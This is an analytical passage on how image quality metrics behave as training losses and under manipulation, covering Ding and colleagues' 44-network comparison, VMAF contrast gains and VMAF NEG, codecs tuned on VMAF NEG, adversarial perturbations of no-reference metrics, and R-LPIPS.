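The experiment used 44 networks, one for each of 11 metrics on each of four tasks: removing strong noise, removing blur of an unknown kind, enlarging images fourfold, and compressing them to at most 0.25 bits per pixel. Each network was trained first to minimise mean absolute error (MAE) and then on its own metric.

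If a network scores badly on the metric it was trained on, the faults in its images may come from poor training. The researchers therefore checked that each network had the best average score on its own metric of the eleven networks for the same task. This held for 43 of the 44 networks, and the exception, the MAE network for deblurring, came second on MAE. The faults in the images are thus mostly due to the metrics.

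Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 then compared the results on 20 photographs. They saw two outputs with the original between them and chose the output with better quality. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs. The table gives each network's average Bradley-Terry score, where a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of comparisons.

| Trained on | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
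|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| LPIPS | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| MAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| MAD | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| NLPD | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
| VIF | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| FSIM | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| VSI | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
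| GMSD | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

DISTS and LPIPS score highest in three of the tasks. On these scores, people would choose the network trained against DISTS over the one trained against MAE about 95% of the time in deblurring, 81% in super-resolution and 75% in compression. The difference between DISTS and LPIPS is statistically significant only in super-resolution. The researchers who ran the experiment also designed DISTS, but the voters did not know the study's purpose.

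In denoising, MS-SSIM and MAE rank highest. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the task, since denoising separates signal from noise, whereas the other three tasks require the network to supply detail that the input has lost. Smooth results suit denoising better. However, the top seven networks score within 0.34 of one another, so the first would beat the seventh only about 58% of the time.

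MS-SSIM never beat MAE by a statistically significant margin, although it predicts ratings on standard test collections far better. With only 20 photographs, the test could have missed a small advantage.

### Worse than before the metric came in

Because every network began with MAE training, the MAE row is roughly the starting point for the others. Six of the ten other metrics (NLPD, CW-SSIM, VIF, FSIM, VSI and GMSD) score below MAE in all four tasks. Some of the gaps are small, but VIF, FSIM, VSI and GMSD are at least 0.99 below MAE in every task, so raters would choose the MAE output at least 73% of the time. In each case, further training over-optimised the network, improving its score on the metric while making its images look worse to human raters.

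The comparison has only two points, the start and the end, so it can't show whether ratings rose at first and then fell, or fell from the beginning. The MAE network also isn't exactly the starting point, since it had its own second round of training, on MAE.

How well a metric predicted human ratings was no guide to how well it worked as a training loss. TID2013 is a standard collection of 3,000 artificially damaged images with human ratings. On its colour images, Ding and colleagues found that VSI had the highest SRCC of the ten metrics they checked, at 0.889, and LPIPS the second lowest, at 0.670. As a training loss, however, LPIPS did better than VSI. Across all ten metrics, the correlation between their ranking by SRCC on TID2013 and their ranking by the human scores in the table is between −0.41 and −0.02, depending on the task. With only ten metrics, none of these correlations differs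 reliably from zero, but they give no sign that better predictors made better losses.

Ding and colleagues also used each metric as a judge of all eleven networks and compared its ranking with the human one. These are some of the SRCCs:

| Metric as judge | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LPIPS | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
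| MAE | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| VSI | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| GMSD | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Part of this follows from the design, because nearly every metric ranks the network trained against it first. Raters put the DISTS and LPIPS networks at or near the top in three tasks, which raises those two metrics' correlations. In denoising, GMSD ranks its own network first, but raters put that network last. With eleven networks, this ten-place error alone lowers the SRCC by 6 × 100/1,320, or 0.45.

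Some of the true correlations may be even lower than these figures. All 44 published SRCCs are positive, including those close to zero, so they could be absolute values. On individual pairs from the denoising task, GMSD agreed with only 41.7% of human votes, which would fit a negative correlation better than a positive one.

PieAPP failed the recovery test, so no network in the experiment was trained on it. Its scores for the finished images still agreed with 73 to 82% of votes in the three tasks other than denoising, nearly as many as LPIPS. This suggests that a many-to-one metric can assess images well if they have not been optimised for it. Ding and colleagues similarly think such metrics may still be useful for monitoring quality or adjusting settings within a limited, well-controlled range.

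### Tracing the artefacts to their causes

The networks failed in recognisably different ways, and in most cases Ding and colleagues could link the fault to the formula.

Blur came mainly from training against MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD. These metrics reward a close match at each position, which favours something like the average of the possible originals. The resulting images were soft but had few other artefacts, which helps explain why two of the three metrics did fairly well with raters.

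Training against FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ringing, ripples that run alongside edges. All three metrics depend heavily or entirely on gradients, meaning how steeply brightness changes across the image. A network can match those gradients with ripples that the original does not have, and errors in brightness or in the exact position of features barely affect the score. The GMSD outputs were also dark, as expected from a metric that ignores brightness.

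Training a network against MAD left white dots in its output images. Part of this metric passes the image through filters that respond to stripes of various widths and directions, and compares simple statistics of the responses. These statistics don't capture the more complicated relationships in real images, so images with dots can have nearly the same statistics as clean ones.

VIF raised the contrast too far. In simplified form, if the test image multiplies the contrast of a small region by $g$ and adds no noise of its own, VIF for that region is

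$$\frac{\log\left(1+g^2\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2\right)}{\log\left(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2\right)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original and $\sigma_n^2$ represents noise in the viewer's own visual system. An exact copy has $g=1$ and scores 1. If $\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2$ is 10, doubling the contrast raises the score to about 1.55, and more contrast raises it further. The denominator contains only the original's statistics, which Ding and colleagues identify as the cause. They suggest including the test image's statistics there as well.

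VIF can, by design, score an enhanced image higher than the original, a useful ability that most full-reference metrics lack. But the formula has no threshold beyond which enhancement counts as excessive. On one example photograph in super-resolution, the network trained on VIF had a PSNR of 17.7 dB, against 27.2 dB for the one trained on MAE.

Several metrics also caused colours to shift. MS-SSIM and NLPD were designed for greyscale images, and the researchers applied them separately to the red, green and blue channels, so neither metric measured hue or saturation directly. One photograph compressed by the network trained on NLPD came out reddish.

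Training against DISTS and LPIPS also caused problems. In denoising, the networks preserved fine detail but could leave noise in smooth areas, since leftover noise can be mistaken for texture. In super-resolution, training against DISTS produced plausible detail that differed from the original. The metric's tolerance for swapped texture presumably makes this more likely, and the false detail would matter in any use that requires accuracy.

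Ding and colleagues note that these artefacts depend partly on the starting point, the network's design and the optimisation method. Training a different network could well expose other weaknesses in the same formulas.

### Optimising the pixels directly

The good results for DISTS and LPIPS seem to conflict with Gu and colleagues' gradient test. In that test, changing an ESRGAN output to improve either metric while keeping its PSNR the same produced serious artefacts.

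The extended paper gives the procedure. Let $I$ be the original, $x_0$ the ESRGAN output and $a=\lVert x_0-I\rVert^2$ its squared error. For a metric $H$ with higher scores better, the task is to

$$\text{maximise } H(x,I)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-I\rVert^2\le a$$

Each round takes a small step that improves the metric and gives a new image $y$. If $y$ is too far from the original, the program pulls it straight back until its error equals the limit:

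$$x = I+\sqrt{a}\,\frac{y-I}{\lVert y-I\rVert}$$

Gu and colleagues write that the constraint stops PSNR from rising, but the printed version limits the error and so stops PSNR from falling. Under that version, the original photograph is an allowed answer. Since no image can score better on DISTS, the artefacts would mean that the search got stuck before reaching it. If PSNR has to stay equal, as the conference paper says and the published images suggest, the original is ruled out. The search must then keep a fixed amount of error and put it where it worsens the DISTS score least, so some visible damage may be unavoidable.

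The researchers argue that a single such image is enough to disprove a metric as a measure of restoration, because restoration methods could exploit the same weakness. This seems too strong, since a pattern that raises the score of one image may be impossible for a network to learn as a general rule. Direct optimisation can adjust every pixel of one photograph, whereas a network must apply the same parameters to thousands of photographs and has no access to the original when it is in use. DISTS and LPIPS both have counter-examples of this kind, yet networks trained on them produced the images people liked best in three of four tasks.

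The test shows that a high score on either metric doesn't guarantee a good image. It is weaker evidence of how much worse the image became, because the researchers judged the results by eye and collected no ratings.

### Does a more accurate metric make a better loss?

The lack of any link between how well a metric predicts ratings and how well it trains a network could be an accident of comparing eleven very different formulas. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, kept the DISTS formula and changed only the network that supplies its features. They used five recognition networks. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional (they slide small filters across the image), and Swin-T and CLIP-ViT are transformers. A sixth, untrained version used VGG-16 with random parameters and random weights in the formula.

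They then trained SwinIR, a fourfold super-resolution model, on each version. As in the earlier experiment, the model was first trained to minimise mean absolute error. The second round used the metric alone in one setting, and in another it added an adversarial loss, which rewards images that a GAN's discriminator classifies as real. They scored the outputs with four no-reference metrics (MANIQA, LIQE, DeQA-Score and VisualQuality-R1), put the scores on a common scale from 1 to 100 and averaged them.

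| Network inside the metric | SRCC with human ratings | Output score, metric alone | Output score, with adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| VGG-16, random | 0.638 | 57.99 | 55.71 |

The SRCCs are averages over four collections of rated images. For comparison, the model trained only on absolute error scored 51.98, and the original photographs scored 64.36.

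When the metric was the only loss, the random network came second, despite being the least accurate metric. CLIP-ViT was somewhat more accurate but came last by a wide margin, below even the model trained only on absolute error. Across the six versions, the SRCC between accuracy as a metric and the score of the outputs is 0.20. Six versions are too few to rule out a real relationship, but accuracy doesn't guarantee a good loss.

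Two properties help explain why a random network works as a loss. The formula still includes the image itself, so only the original gets a perfect score, and random filters still respond to edges and texture. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single layer of random filters could generate convincing textures, given enough measurements. Perhaps a loss mainly needs measurements that determine the image and gradients that guide training towards a good result, while a metric also needs to weight errors as people do.

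### What four automatic judges can settle

No people rated these images, so the study compares metrics with other metrics. Zhang and colleagues chose no-reference metrics because a full-reference metric would favour models trained on a similar one. That is a fair reason, but no-reference metrics don't use the original image, so they can't penalise a sharp detail that is wrong.

The evaluation metrics also disagree with one another. MANIQA scored the CLIP-ViT outputs at 28.02, far below the 48.50 for the model trained on absolute error. Two other metrics also rated the CLIP-ViT outputs worse, and the researchers describe long invented streaks in the fine textures of the transformer-based versions. LIQE rated the CLIP-ViT outputs better, at 59.02 against 54.57, possibly because LIQE is itself built on CLIP.

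The highest scores look doubtful as well. Zhang and colleagues report visible checkerboard patterns in images from the random network, yet its DeQA-Score was 64.05, close to the originals' 64.96. With adversarial loss, three of the five trained versions had higher LIQE scores than the original photographs. Those images might look better than the originals, but no-reference scores can also rise just because an image is sharper.

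The finding that the random network beat ResNet-50 is more reliable, since it scored 3 to 5 points higher under all four judges. The 17-point gap between CLIP-ViT and the best version is also too large to dismiss. Differences of a point or two could easily reverse with human raters.

### Adversarial loss as a remedy

With adversarial loss, the five trained versions all scored between 61.64 and 62.12, a gain of about 20 points for CLIP-ViT. In the published examples, the checkerboard patterns largely disappeared and the versions became hard to tell apart. Because the discriminator keeps learning during training, a repeated artefact soon stops reducing the generator's loss.

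Zhang and colleagues conclude that once the metric is reasonably accurate, the adversarial loss largely determines the result, and they question how much further improving the metric would help. Their numbers fit this conclusion, but automatic judges that favour realistic texture would presumably give the images similar scores even if some were less faithful to the reference than others.

Adding the discriminator did not improve the random network, whose average fell from 57.99 to 55.71. The researchers infer that adversarial loss needs an adequate full-reference metric beside it. This is plausible, because the discriminator here tests only whether an image looks real, so the metric has to keep the image close to its original. Even here, though, the random network's LIQE score was higher with adversarial loss than without it.

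Adding absolute error to the metric was a less reliable remedy. Zhang and colleagues call its effect marginal, and for VGG-16 it made almost no difference (58.83 against 59.37). But for CLIP-ViT it raised the average from 42.04 to 52.86, about what that model had scored before the metric was introduced. A small pixel term seems to limit the damage from a bad metric but not to improve results with a good one.

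The discriminator's design also matters. A standard discriminator produces one output for the whole image, while a patch-level one produces a separate output for each region. Patch-level discriminators raised the average score by 0.15 to 0.52 points, too little to mean much without human ratings. Discriminators differed more in stability. When the weight of the adversarial loss was increased, results remained stable with a ResNet-50 discriminator but collapsed with DINOv2, a transformer.

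Ding and colleagues had tried a similar combination earlier. In DeblurGAN-v2, a GAN that removes blur, they replaced the mixture of pixel error and VGG feature error with DISTS, keeping a small adversarial term. The average DISTS score on a test set improved from 0.22 to 0.18, which was to be expected because DISTS was the training loss. Two example photographs had sharper edges and stronger contrast, but nobody rated the images.

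A discriminator that trains a generator well is still a poor metric. Ding and colleagues found that the probability it assigns to an image being generated had an SRCC of only 0.366 with human ratings on an older collection of damaged photographs. Zhang and colleagues built DISTS-style metrics on discriminators' features. With a ResNet-50 discriminator, the average SRCC was 0.662, compared with 0.810 for the same network trained to recognise objects and 0.667 for one with random parameters. They describe the discriminator's features as a small improvement over random ones, but the discriminator's average was slightly lower.

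## Edits that raise a score without improving the image

A sharpening filter, a contrast adjustment or a pattern of changes too faint to see can raise an image's score without any training. This is possible because a metric may be highly sensitive to changes that people cannot see, or may fail to penalise, or even reward, changes that people dislike. In the first case, the score can rise while the image looks the same. Only the second can produce over-optimisation, which requires human-rated quality to fall.

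### Contrast edits and VMAF

VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) is a full-reference metric that Netflix developed to predict how viewers would rate compressed films and television. For each frame, it computes VIF at four scales, a detail loss metric (DLM) and a measure of motion. Support vector regression, a method of fitting a curve to examples, then combines these numbers into one score that approximates viewers' mean opinion scores. By default, the program limits the score to between 0 and 100.

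Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, raised VMAF scores with two ordinary edits. Unsharp masking increases the contrast at edges, and histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values more evenly over the available range. They applied the edits to four videos, compressed the results, and searched for settings that raised VMAF while leaving SSIM nearly unchanged. On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Unsharp masking clearly raised VMAF on two other videos but had no effect on the fourth, a running crowd, which already had high contrast.

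The researchers wanted to show that a company could cheat in a comparison of video codecs (programs that compress and decompress video) by adjusting the contrast first. They collected no human ratings. The edited and unedited versions look almost the same in the frames they published, so this is mostly evidence that an edit can raise the VMAF score without visibly improving the image. It does not show that an edit can raise the score while damaging the image.

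Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, explains why the score rises. One reason is VIF, which exceeds 1 when the test image has more contrast than the original. The other is an exception in DLM. This metric breaks both images into wavelet coefficients, numbers that record how strong the detail is at a given place, size and direction. If the original has the coefficient $O$ and the test image has $T$, the detail that survives is

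$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{T}{O}\right)\cdot O$$

where the clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. For an original coefficient of 10, a test value of 6 counts as 6, and a test value of 15 counts as 10. But if the vertical and horizontal coefficients have grown in nearly the same proportion, DLM treats the change as contrast enhancement and counts the full 15. The score can then exceed that of a perfect copy.

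Li regards some of the VMAF gain from enhancement as legitimate. Viewers may well prefer an image with slightly more sharpness or contrast, and PSNR and SSIM cannot measure that improvement. But VMAF still overestimates quality when the enhancement is excessive.

### What VMAF NEG changed

For codec comparisons, Netflix wanted to measure the effect of compression alone. It therefore released VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which limits the contrast gain in VIF to 1 and does not let surviving detail in DLM exceed the original. The 15 in the example above counts as 10 again. Li tested both versions on one frame of a standard clip, without the cut-off at 100:

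| Image | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| After histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed in a mode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows come from libaom, an open-source video encoder with an optional mode that processes the picture to raise VMAF. The two versions of the metric rank libaom's outputs differently.

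For the sharpened frame, all four VIF values were below 1 even without the limits, so DLM alone raised VMAF above the original's score. NEG puts the sharpened frame 12 points below the original, presumably because the excess contrast now counts as an addition to the picture, and such additions can mask real detail.

Li found that the limits did not change the metric's correlation with human ratings on two collections of compressed videos, although they typically lowered the scores by 1 to 3 points. If some viewers like mild sharpening, penalising it should have reduced the correlation.

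A larger comparison did find NEG less accurate than ordinary VMAF. Antsiferova, Yakovenko and colleagues (2021), in *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons*, used 789 compressed videos from four codec comparisons and more than 320,000 human responses to pairs of them. The ordinary versions of VMAF correlated best with the human results, followed by NEG, which was roughly level with MS-SSIM. The two findings are compatible if some of the codecs in the larger comparison enhanced the picture in ways that viewers liked, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They recommend ordinary VMAF for comparing versions of one's own codec, where nobody has a reason to cheat. Elsewhere they accept NEG's lower accuracy in exchange for protection against cheating.

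They also mention that tuning a codec for a metric can help. In one of their university's tests with viewers, an encoder setting that raises SSIM also made the video look better.

*VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the metric in June 2026. NEG is now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the post, also titled *VMAF v1*. The experiments in this section all used earlier versions.

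### Codecs trained on VMAF NEG

NEG's limits stop two known edits from raising the score. *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues, February 2026) showed that training can find others. The researchers used three neural image codecs, Cheng2020, Mbt2018 and TCM. In each, an encoder network compresses the picture into a code and a decoder network reconstructs the picture from it. They fine-tuned either the encoder or the decoder to raise VMAF NEG and left the other unchanged. When they tuned the encoder, they kept the file size within 1% of its earlier value.

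Each cell gives the PSNR in decibels, then the VMAF NEG score for brightness. The loss in the last column is weighted 80% on VMAF NEG and 10% each on MSE and MS-SSIM.

| Codec | Before | Encoder tuned | Decoder tuned | Decoder tuned, mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 31.55 / 79.8 | 29.22 / 82.8 | 13.86 / 85.1 | 31.09 / 81.8 |
| Mbt2018 | 31.68 / 78.8 | 29.94 / 82.5 | 20.91 / 82.0 | 31.23 / 81.2 |
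| TCM | 35.20 / 87.2 | 31.91 / 89.4 | 13.61 / 89.9 | 34.65 / 89.0 |

Tuning the decoder on VMAF NEG alone caused large pixel errors. A PSNR of 13.86 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 52 brightness levels out of 255. The Cheng2020 decoder covered its images with horizontal lines and added ringing at edges, and the other two decoders added a fine checkerboard. The VMAF NEG score still rose in every case. This is the second fault, although the researchers judged for themselves that the images look worse and asked no raters.

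Most of the damage came from the end of the decoder. Tuning only the first block of the Cheng2020 decoder lowered PSNR by 0.6 dB. Tuning only the last block lowered it by 8 dB, although that block has only about 10,000 parameters, compared with about 300,000 in the first.

Li's formulas suggest two reasons why a bad image can score well on VMAF. VMAF takes DLM from an older metric but leaves out that metric's other half, which measures added impairments. DLM also caps each coefficient at its original value, so if the original is 10, test values of 10 and 40 both count as 10. Together these remove one check against added patterns, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because VIF does penalise such patterns.

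Neither VIF nor DLM measures average brightness. VIF uses only variances and covariances, and DLM uses only the coefficients for detail, so making the whole picture 50 levels brighter changes neither score, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum. After decoder tuning, TCM had the lowest PSNR of the three models, yet its MS-SSIM was still 0.931, against 0.538 for Cheng2020. MS-SSIM mainly compares structure, so much of TCM's error may come from a shift in brightness or colour.

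Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, give further evidence that VMAF fails to penalise serious damage. They repeated Ding and colleagues' recovery test with ordinary VMAF, starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the score reached 100, but the picture was still very poor. As they continued, the score climbed to 305 and the picture improved, though it never matched the original. Optimising for DLM alone recovered almost nothing of the photograph, while optimising for VIF at its finest scale recovered most of it.

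### Mixing three metrics

Fingscheidt and colleagues' remedy is to train on several metrics at once. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=R+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}+\beta\beta'(1-\text{MS-SSIM})+\gamma\gamma'(100-\text{VMAF NEG})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the number of bits per pixel and $\lambda$ sets how much quality matters relative to file size. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The constants $\beta'$ and $\gamma'$ bring the three terms to a similar size before tuning, so each weight is roughly its metric's share.

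Giving the other two metrics a small share was enough to prevent the collapse. With 10% each for MSE and MS-SSIM, the Cheng2020 decoder lost only 0.5 dB and kept a gain of 2 points on VMAF NEG. In Zhang and colleagues' super-resolution experiment, a pixel term similarly undid most of the harm from the CLIP-ViT metric.

To choose the best mixture, Fingscheidt and colleagues ranked eight losses on PSNR, MS-SSIM and VMAF NEG for each codec and added up the ranks. The best loss for encoders was 20% MSE, 40% MS-SSIM and 40% VMAF NEG, which totalled 29, compared with 39 for MSE alone. The best for decoders was 80% MSE and 10% each of MS-SSIM and VMAF NEG, which totalled 25, compared with 31 for MSE alone.

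These rankings are weak evidence about the best weights. The same three metrics are used in the loss and in scoring the results, which gives a mixture an advantage. Ranks also don't show how large a failure is. The decoders tuned on VMAF NEG alone produced the worst images in the study, but their total (38) is better than that of the decoders tuned on MS-SSIM alone (40), which lost only about 0.2 dB.

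The decoder winner also depends on one doubtful score, the 82.22 that the Cheng2020 decoder got with 10% of the weight on VMAF NEG. Weights of 20 to 80% gave only 80.73 to 81.82. If the doubtful score had followed the trend, it would have been about 80.2, and three mixtures would have tied for first place. When the researchers compared images by eye, they preferred their winning mixture for encoders, mainly on the TCM images. For decoders, they ruled out VMAF NEG on its own but saw no clear winner among the other options.

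### Sharpening and no-reference metrics

No-reference metrics score an image without comparing it to an original, so oversharpening is even harder to detect. Hu and colleagues report that sharpening images with an unsharp mask noticeably raises their MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA scores.

They report gains from an even smaller choice, whether a program applies anti-aliasing (a slight blur) before it shrinks an image. Suppose an image has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between brightness 78 and 178, and a program shrinks it to a third of its width. Keeping every third pixel gives 78, 178, 78, 178, which keeps the full contrast but makes the stripes three times too wide for the scene. Averaging each group of three pixels first gives about 111, 145, 111, 145, so the false stripes are much fainter. Skipping the blur therefore leaves stronger fine detail in the small image, and it is presumably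 the choice that raises the scores, since Hu and colleagues conclude that these metrics partly equate high-frequency variation (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) with quality.

The same bias towards fine detail is a problem when blur belongs in the picture, such as the soft background a portrait photographer may want or the motion blur of a moving car. In Hu and colleagues' examples, the metrics give higher scores to versions with more fine detail everywhere, sometimes scoring them above the original photographs.

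Some sharpening improves a soft image, so the score should rise at first. The problem is that it keeps rising past the point where people would stop preferring more sharpness. Hu and colleagues support this claim with example images and their own judgement of them. Finding the point where preference stops increasing would require ratings at several strengths of sharpening.

### How tiny changes add up

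The edits so far are ones that anybody might make with photo software. A program can also compute a change for a particular metric and image, choosing every pixel's shift to raise the score. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. A simple linear score shows why it can be so effective. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixel values $x_i$, which run from 0 to 1:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i$$

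If each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight (up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative), every term contributes to the rise:

$$\Delta s=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = n\,\varepsilon\,\overline{|w|}$$

where $\overline{|w|}$ is the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.0001, and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The score then rises by 786,432 × 0.0001/255, or about 0.31. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is nearly a third of the range, for a change with a PSNR of 48 dB that nobody would notice.

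Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical change is only about 0.0003, nearly 900 times smaller. A normal test collection can therefore miss the problem, because it may contain plenty of noisy images but hardly any whose noise lines up with the metric's weights.

Deep networks are not linear. For a small enough change $\delta$, though, any smooth score behaves approximately as if it were:

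$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\nabla s(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla s$ takes the place of the weights. This linear approximation becomes less reliable as the change to the image grows, because the gradient changes with the image. A single step along the gradient can therefore fail to raise the score when many small steps, each with a new gradient, succeed. In a 2023 benchmark, one step lowered the scores from HyperIQA, a learned no-reference metric, while repeated steps raised them considerably.

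The linear example fits distances such as LPIPS less well. The distance between an image and itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and small changes increase the distance roughly with the square of their size. VMAF doesn't follow the linear pattern either. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that shifting each pixel by at most one brightness level could raise the VMAF score by up to 10 points. They also found that the average gain grew roughly as the shift to the power of 2.2, so doubling the shift would multiply the average gain by about 4.6.

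The perturbations showed two different faults as they grew. At a PSNR of 40 dB, one image scored 134 but looked almost unchanged. At about 30 dB, some images scored very high despite visible artefacts. Unsharp masking and histogram equalisation raised scores much less at the same PSNR. The perturbations did partly resemble sharpening, since they followed edges and tended to be larger at bright pixels.

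### Fifteen no-reference metrics

The HyperIQA result comes from *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 15 learned metrics and nine ways of computing a perturbation. Some of these methods use one fixed pattern for every image, and others compute a new perturbation for each. The researchers rescaled the metrics so that scores before perturbation ran from 0 to 1.

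The table's first column gives the average rise in score over all nine methods. The other columns give a signed distance between the scores before and after, where a negative number means the scores fell.

| Metric | Average rise | One fixed pattern | One gradient step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | −0.39 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| RankIQA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
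| HyperIQA | 0.23 | 0.07 | −0.41 | 1.37 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| FPR | 2.59 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 3.34 |

All 15 metrics were susceptible to these edits. FPR, which estimates what the undamaged image looked like, was the least stable, and its scores rose on average by more than twice their full original range. Antsiferova and colleagues list MANIQA among the most stable metrics and describe it and four others as safer to use in practice.

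That advice depends on the kind of change. Much of MANIQA's good average comes from the fixed patterns, which tended to lower its score. It ranked 12th of 15 against the version of repeated steps shown in the table and ninth against two similar versions, but third and fourth against two methods that also try to keep the change inconspicuous. The repeated steps are the more relevant test for anyone planning to train a model against a metric, since training also follows the metric's gradient many times.

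A metric that is stable against faint patterns can still misjudge visible edits. MANIQA is one of the three metrics whose scores Hu and colleagues raised with plain sharpening. Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that the stable metrics often crop or resize the image before scoring it. Resizing removes faint pixel-level patterns, but it could also remove fine damage that a viewer would see at full size.

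The benchmark used SSIM, PSNR and MSE to estimate how visible each change was. It therefore shows that the scores are unstable, but does not directly measure how many of the changed images people would have rated worse.

### Training LPIPS to resist perturbations

One remedy is to include perturbed images when training the metric. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, did this with LPIPS. They first demonstrated the problem by perturbing images to maximise the LPIPS distance between each original and its altered copy, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly every image in their test set then had a distance above 0.5. The researchers describe these changes as nearly imperceptible, although earlier research had treated 0.5 as the point where people can see a difference.

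However, a bound of 0.05 is fairly loose. It allows a shift of almost 13 levels out of 255, and if every pixel moved that far, PSNR would be only 26 dB. Noise of that strength can be visible in smooth areas such as sky. LPIPS clearly exaggerated the difference, but without raters the experiment can't show that the true difference was close to zero.

Their metric, R-LPIPS, keeps the LPIPS formula and changes how its parameters are fitted. Each human judgement behind LPIPS compares a reference patch $x$ with two distorted copies, $x_0$ and $x_1$. For each example, adversarial training first finds the small perturbation $\delta$ of $x_0$ that makes the metric's prediction worst, and then adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction on that perturbed example:

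$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1),\,h\big)$$

Here $d_w$ is the distance with feature weights $w$, $h$ is the human judgement, $\theta$ is a small network that predicts $h$ from the two distances, and $\ell$ measures the error in that prediction.

The table shows how often each metric agreed with people, in per cent, before and after $x_0$ was perturbed by at most 8/255. The last row is the plain average over all six kinds of distortion in the data.

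| Distortion | LPIPS | LPIPS, perturbed | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur and so on) | 74.6 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| Made by neural networks | 83.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| Super-resolution | 71.4 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| Average of six kinds | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 62.4 |

Adversarial training recovered about a quarter of the lost agreement on average, or about a third when the researchers perturbed both copies. It caused only small losses, except for a drop of 3.6 points on traditional distortions. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, though R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS on colour distortions when $x_0$ was perturbed.

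They also report that R-LPIPS gave small distances to the images that had fooled LPIPS, and that its distances stayed well below 0.5 even when they computed perturbations against R-LPIPS itself. This result is less informative than it looks, because the fitting process determines only which copy is closer. The new metric can therefore have a different scale, and a distance of 0.5 need not mean the same thing on both metrics.

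The large distances in this experiment are an example of the first fault. Training a network against LPIPS minimises the distance, so it favours the opposite error, a small distance between images that look different. A metric that resists one kind of error may still make the other.

Fingscheidt and colleagues describe a similar project for VMAF, Stable VMAF (2025), in which Lavrushkin and colleagues trained a substitute for the metric on a dataset that included images that had fooled the original. The substitute was more robust, but they did not train a codec with it.

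### From perturbations to training

Computing a perturbation and training a generator both start from the same quantity, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. In the first case, the program moves the pixels along that gradient directly. In the second, it can change the pixels only by changing the generator's parameters. Let $J$ describe how each pixel responds to each parameter. One small training step of size $\eta$ on a single image changes that image by about

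$$\Delta x\approx \eta\,JJ^{\top}\nabla_x s$$

If the generator could change every pixel independently, $JJ^{\top}$ would not change the gradient's direction, and training would apply the perturbation that raises the score fastest. A real generator can make some pixel changes easily and others not at all. It also uses the same parameters for every image, so a change that raises one image's score and lowers another's tends to cancel out.

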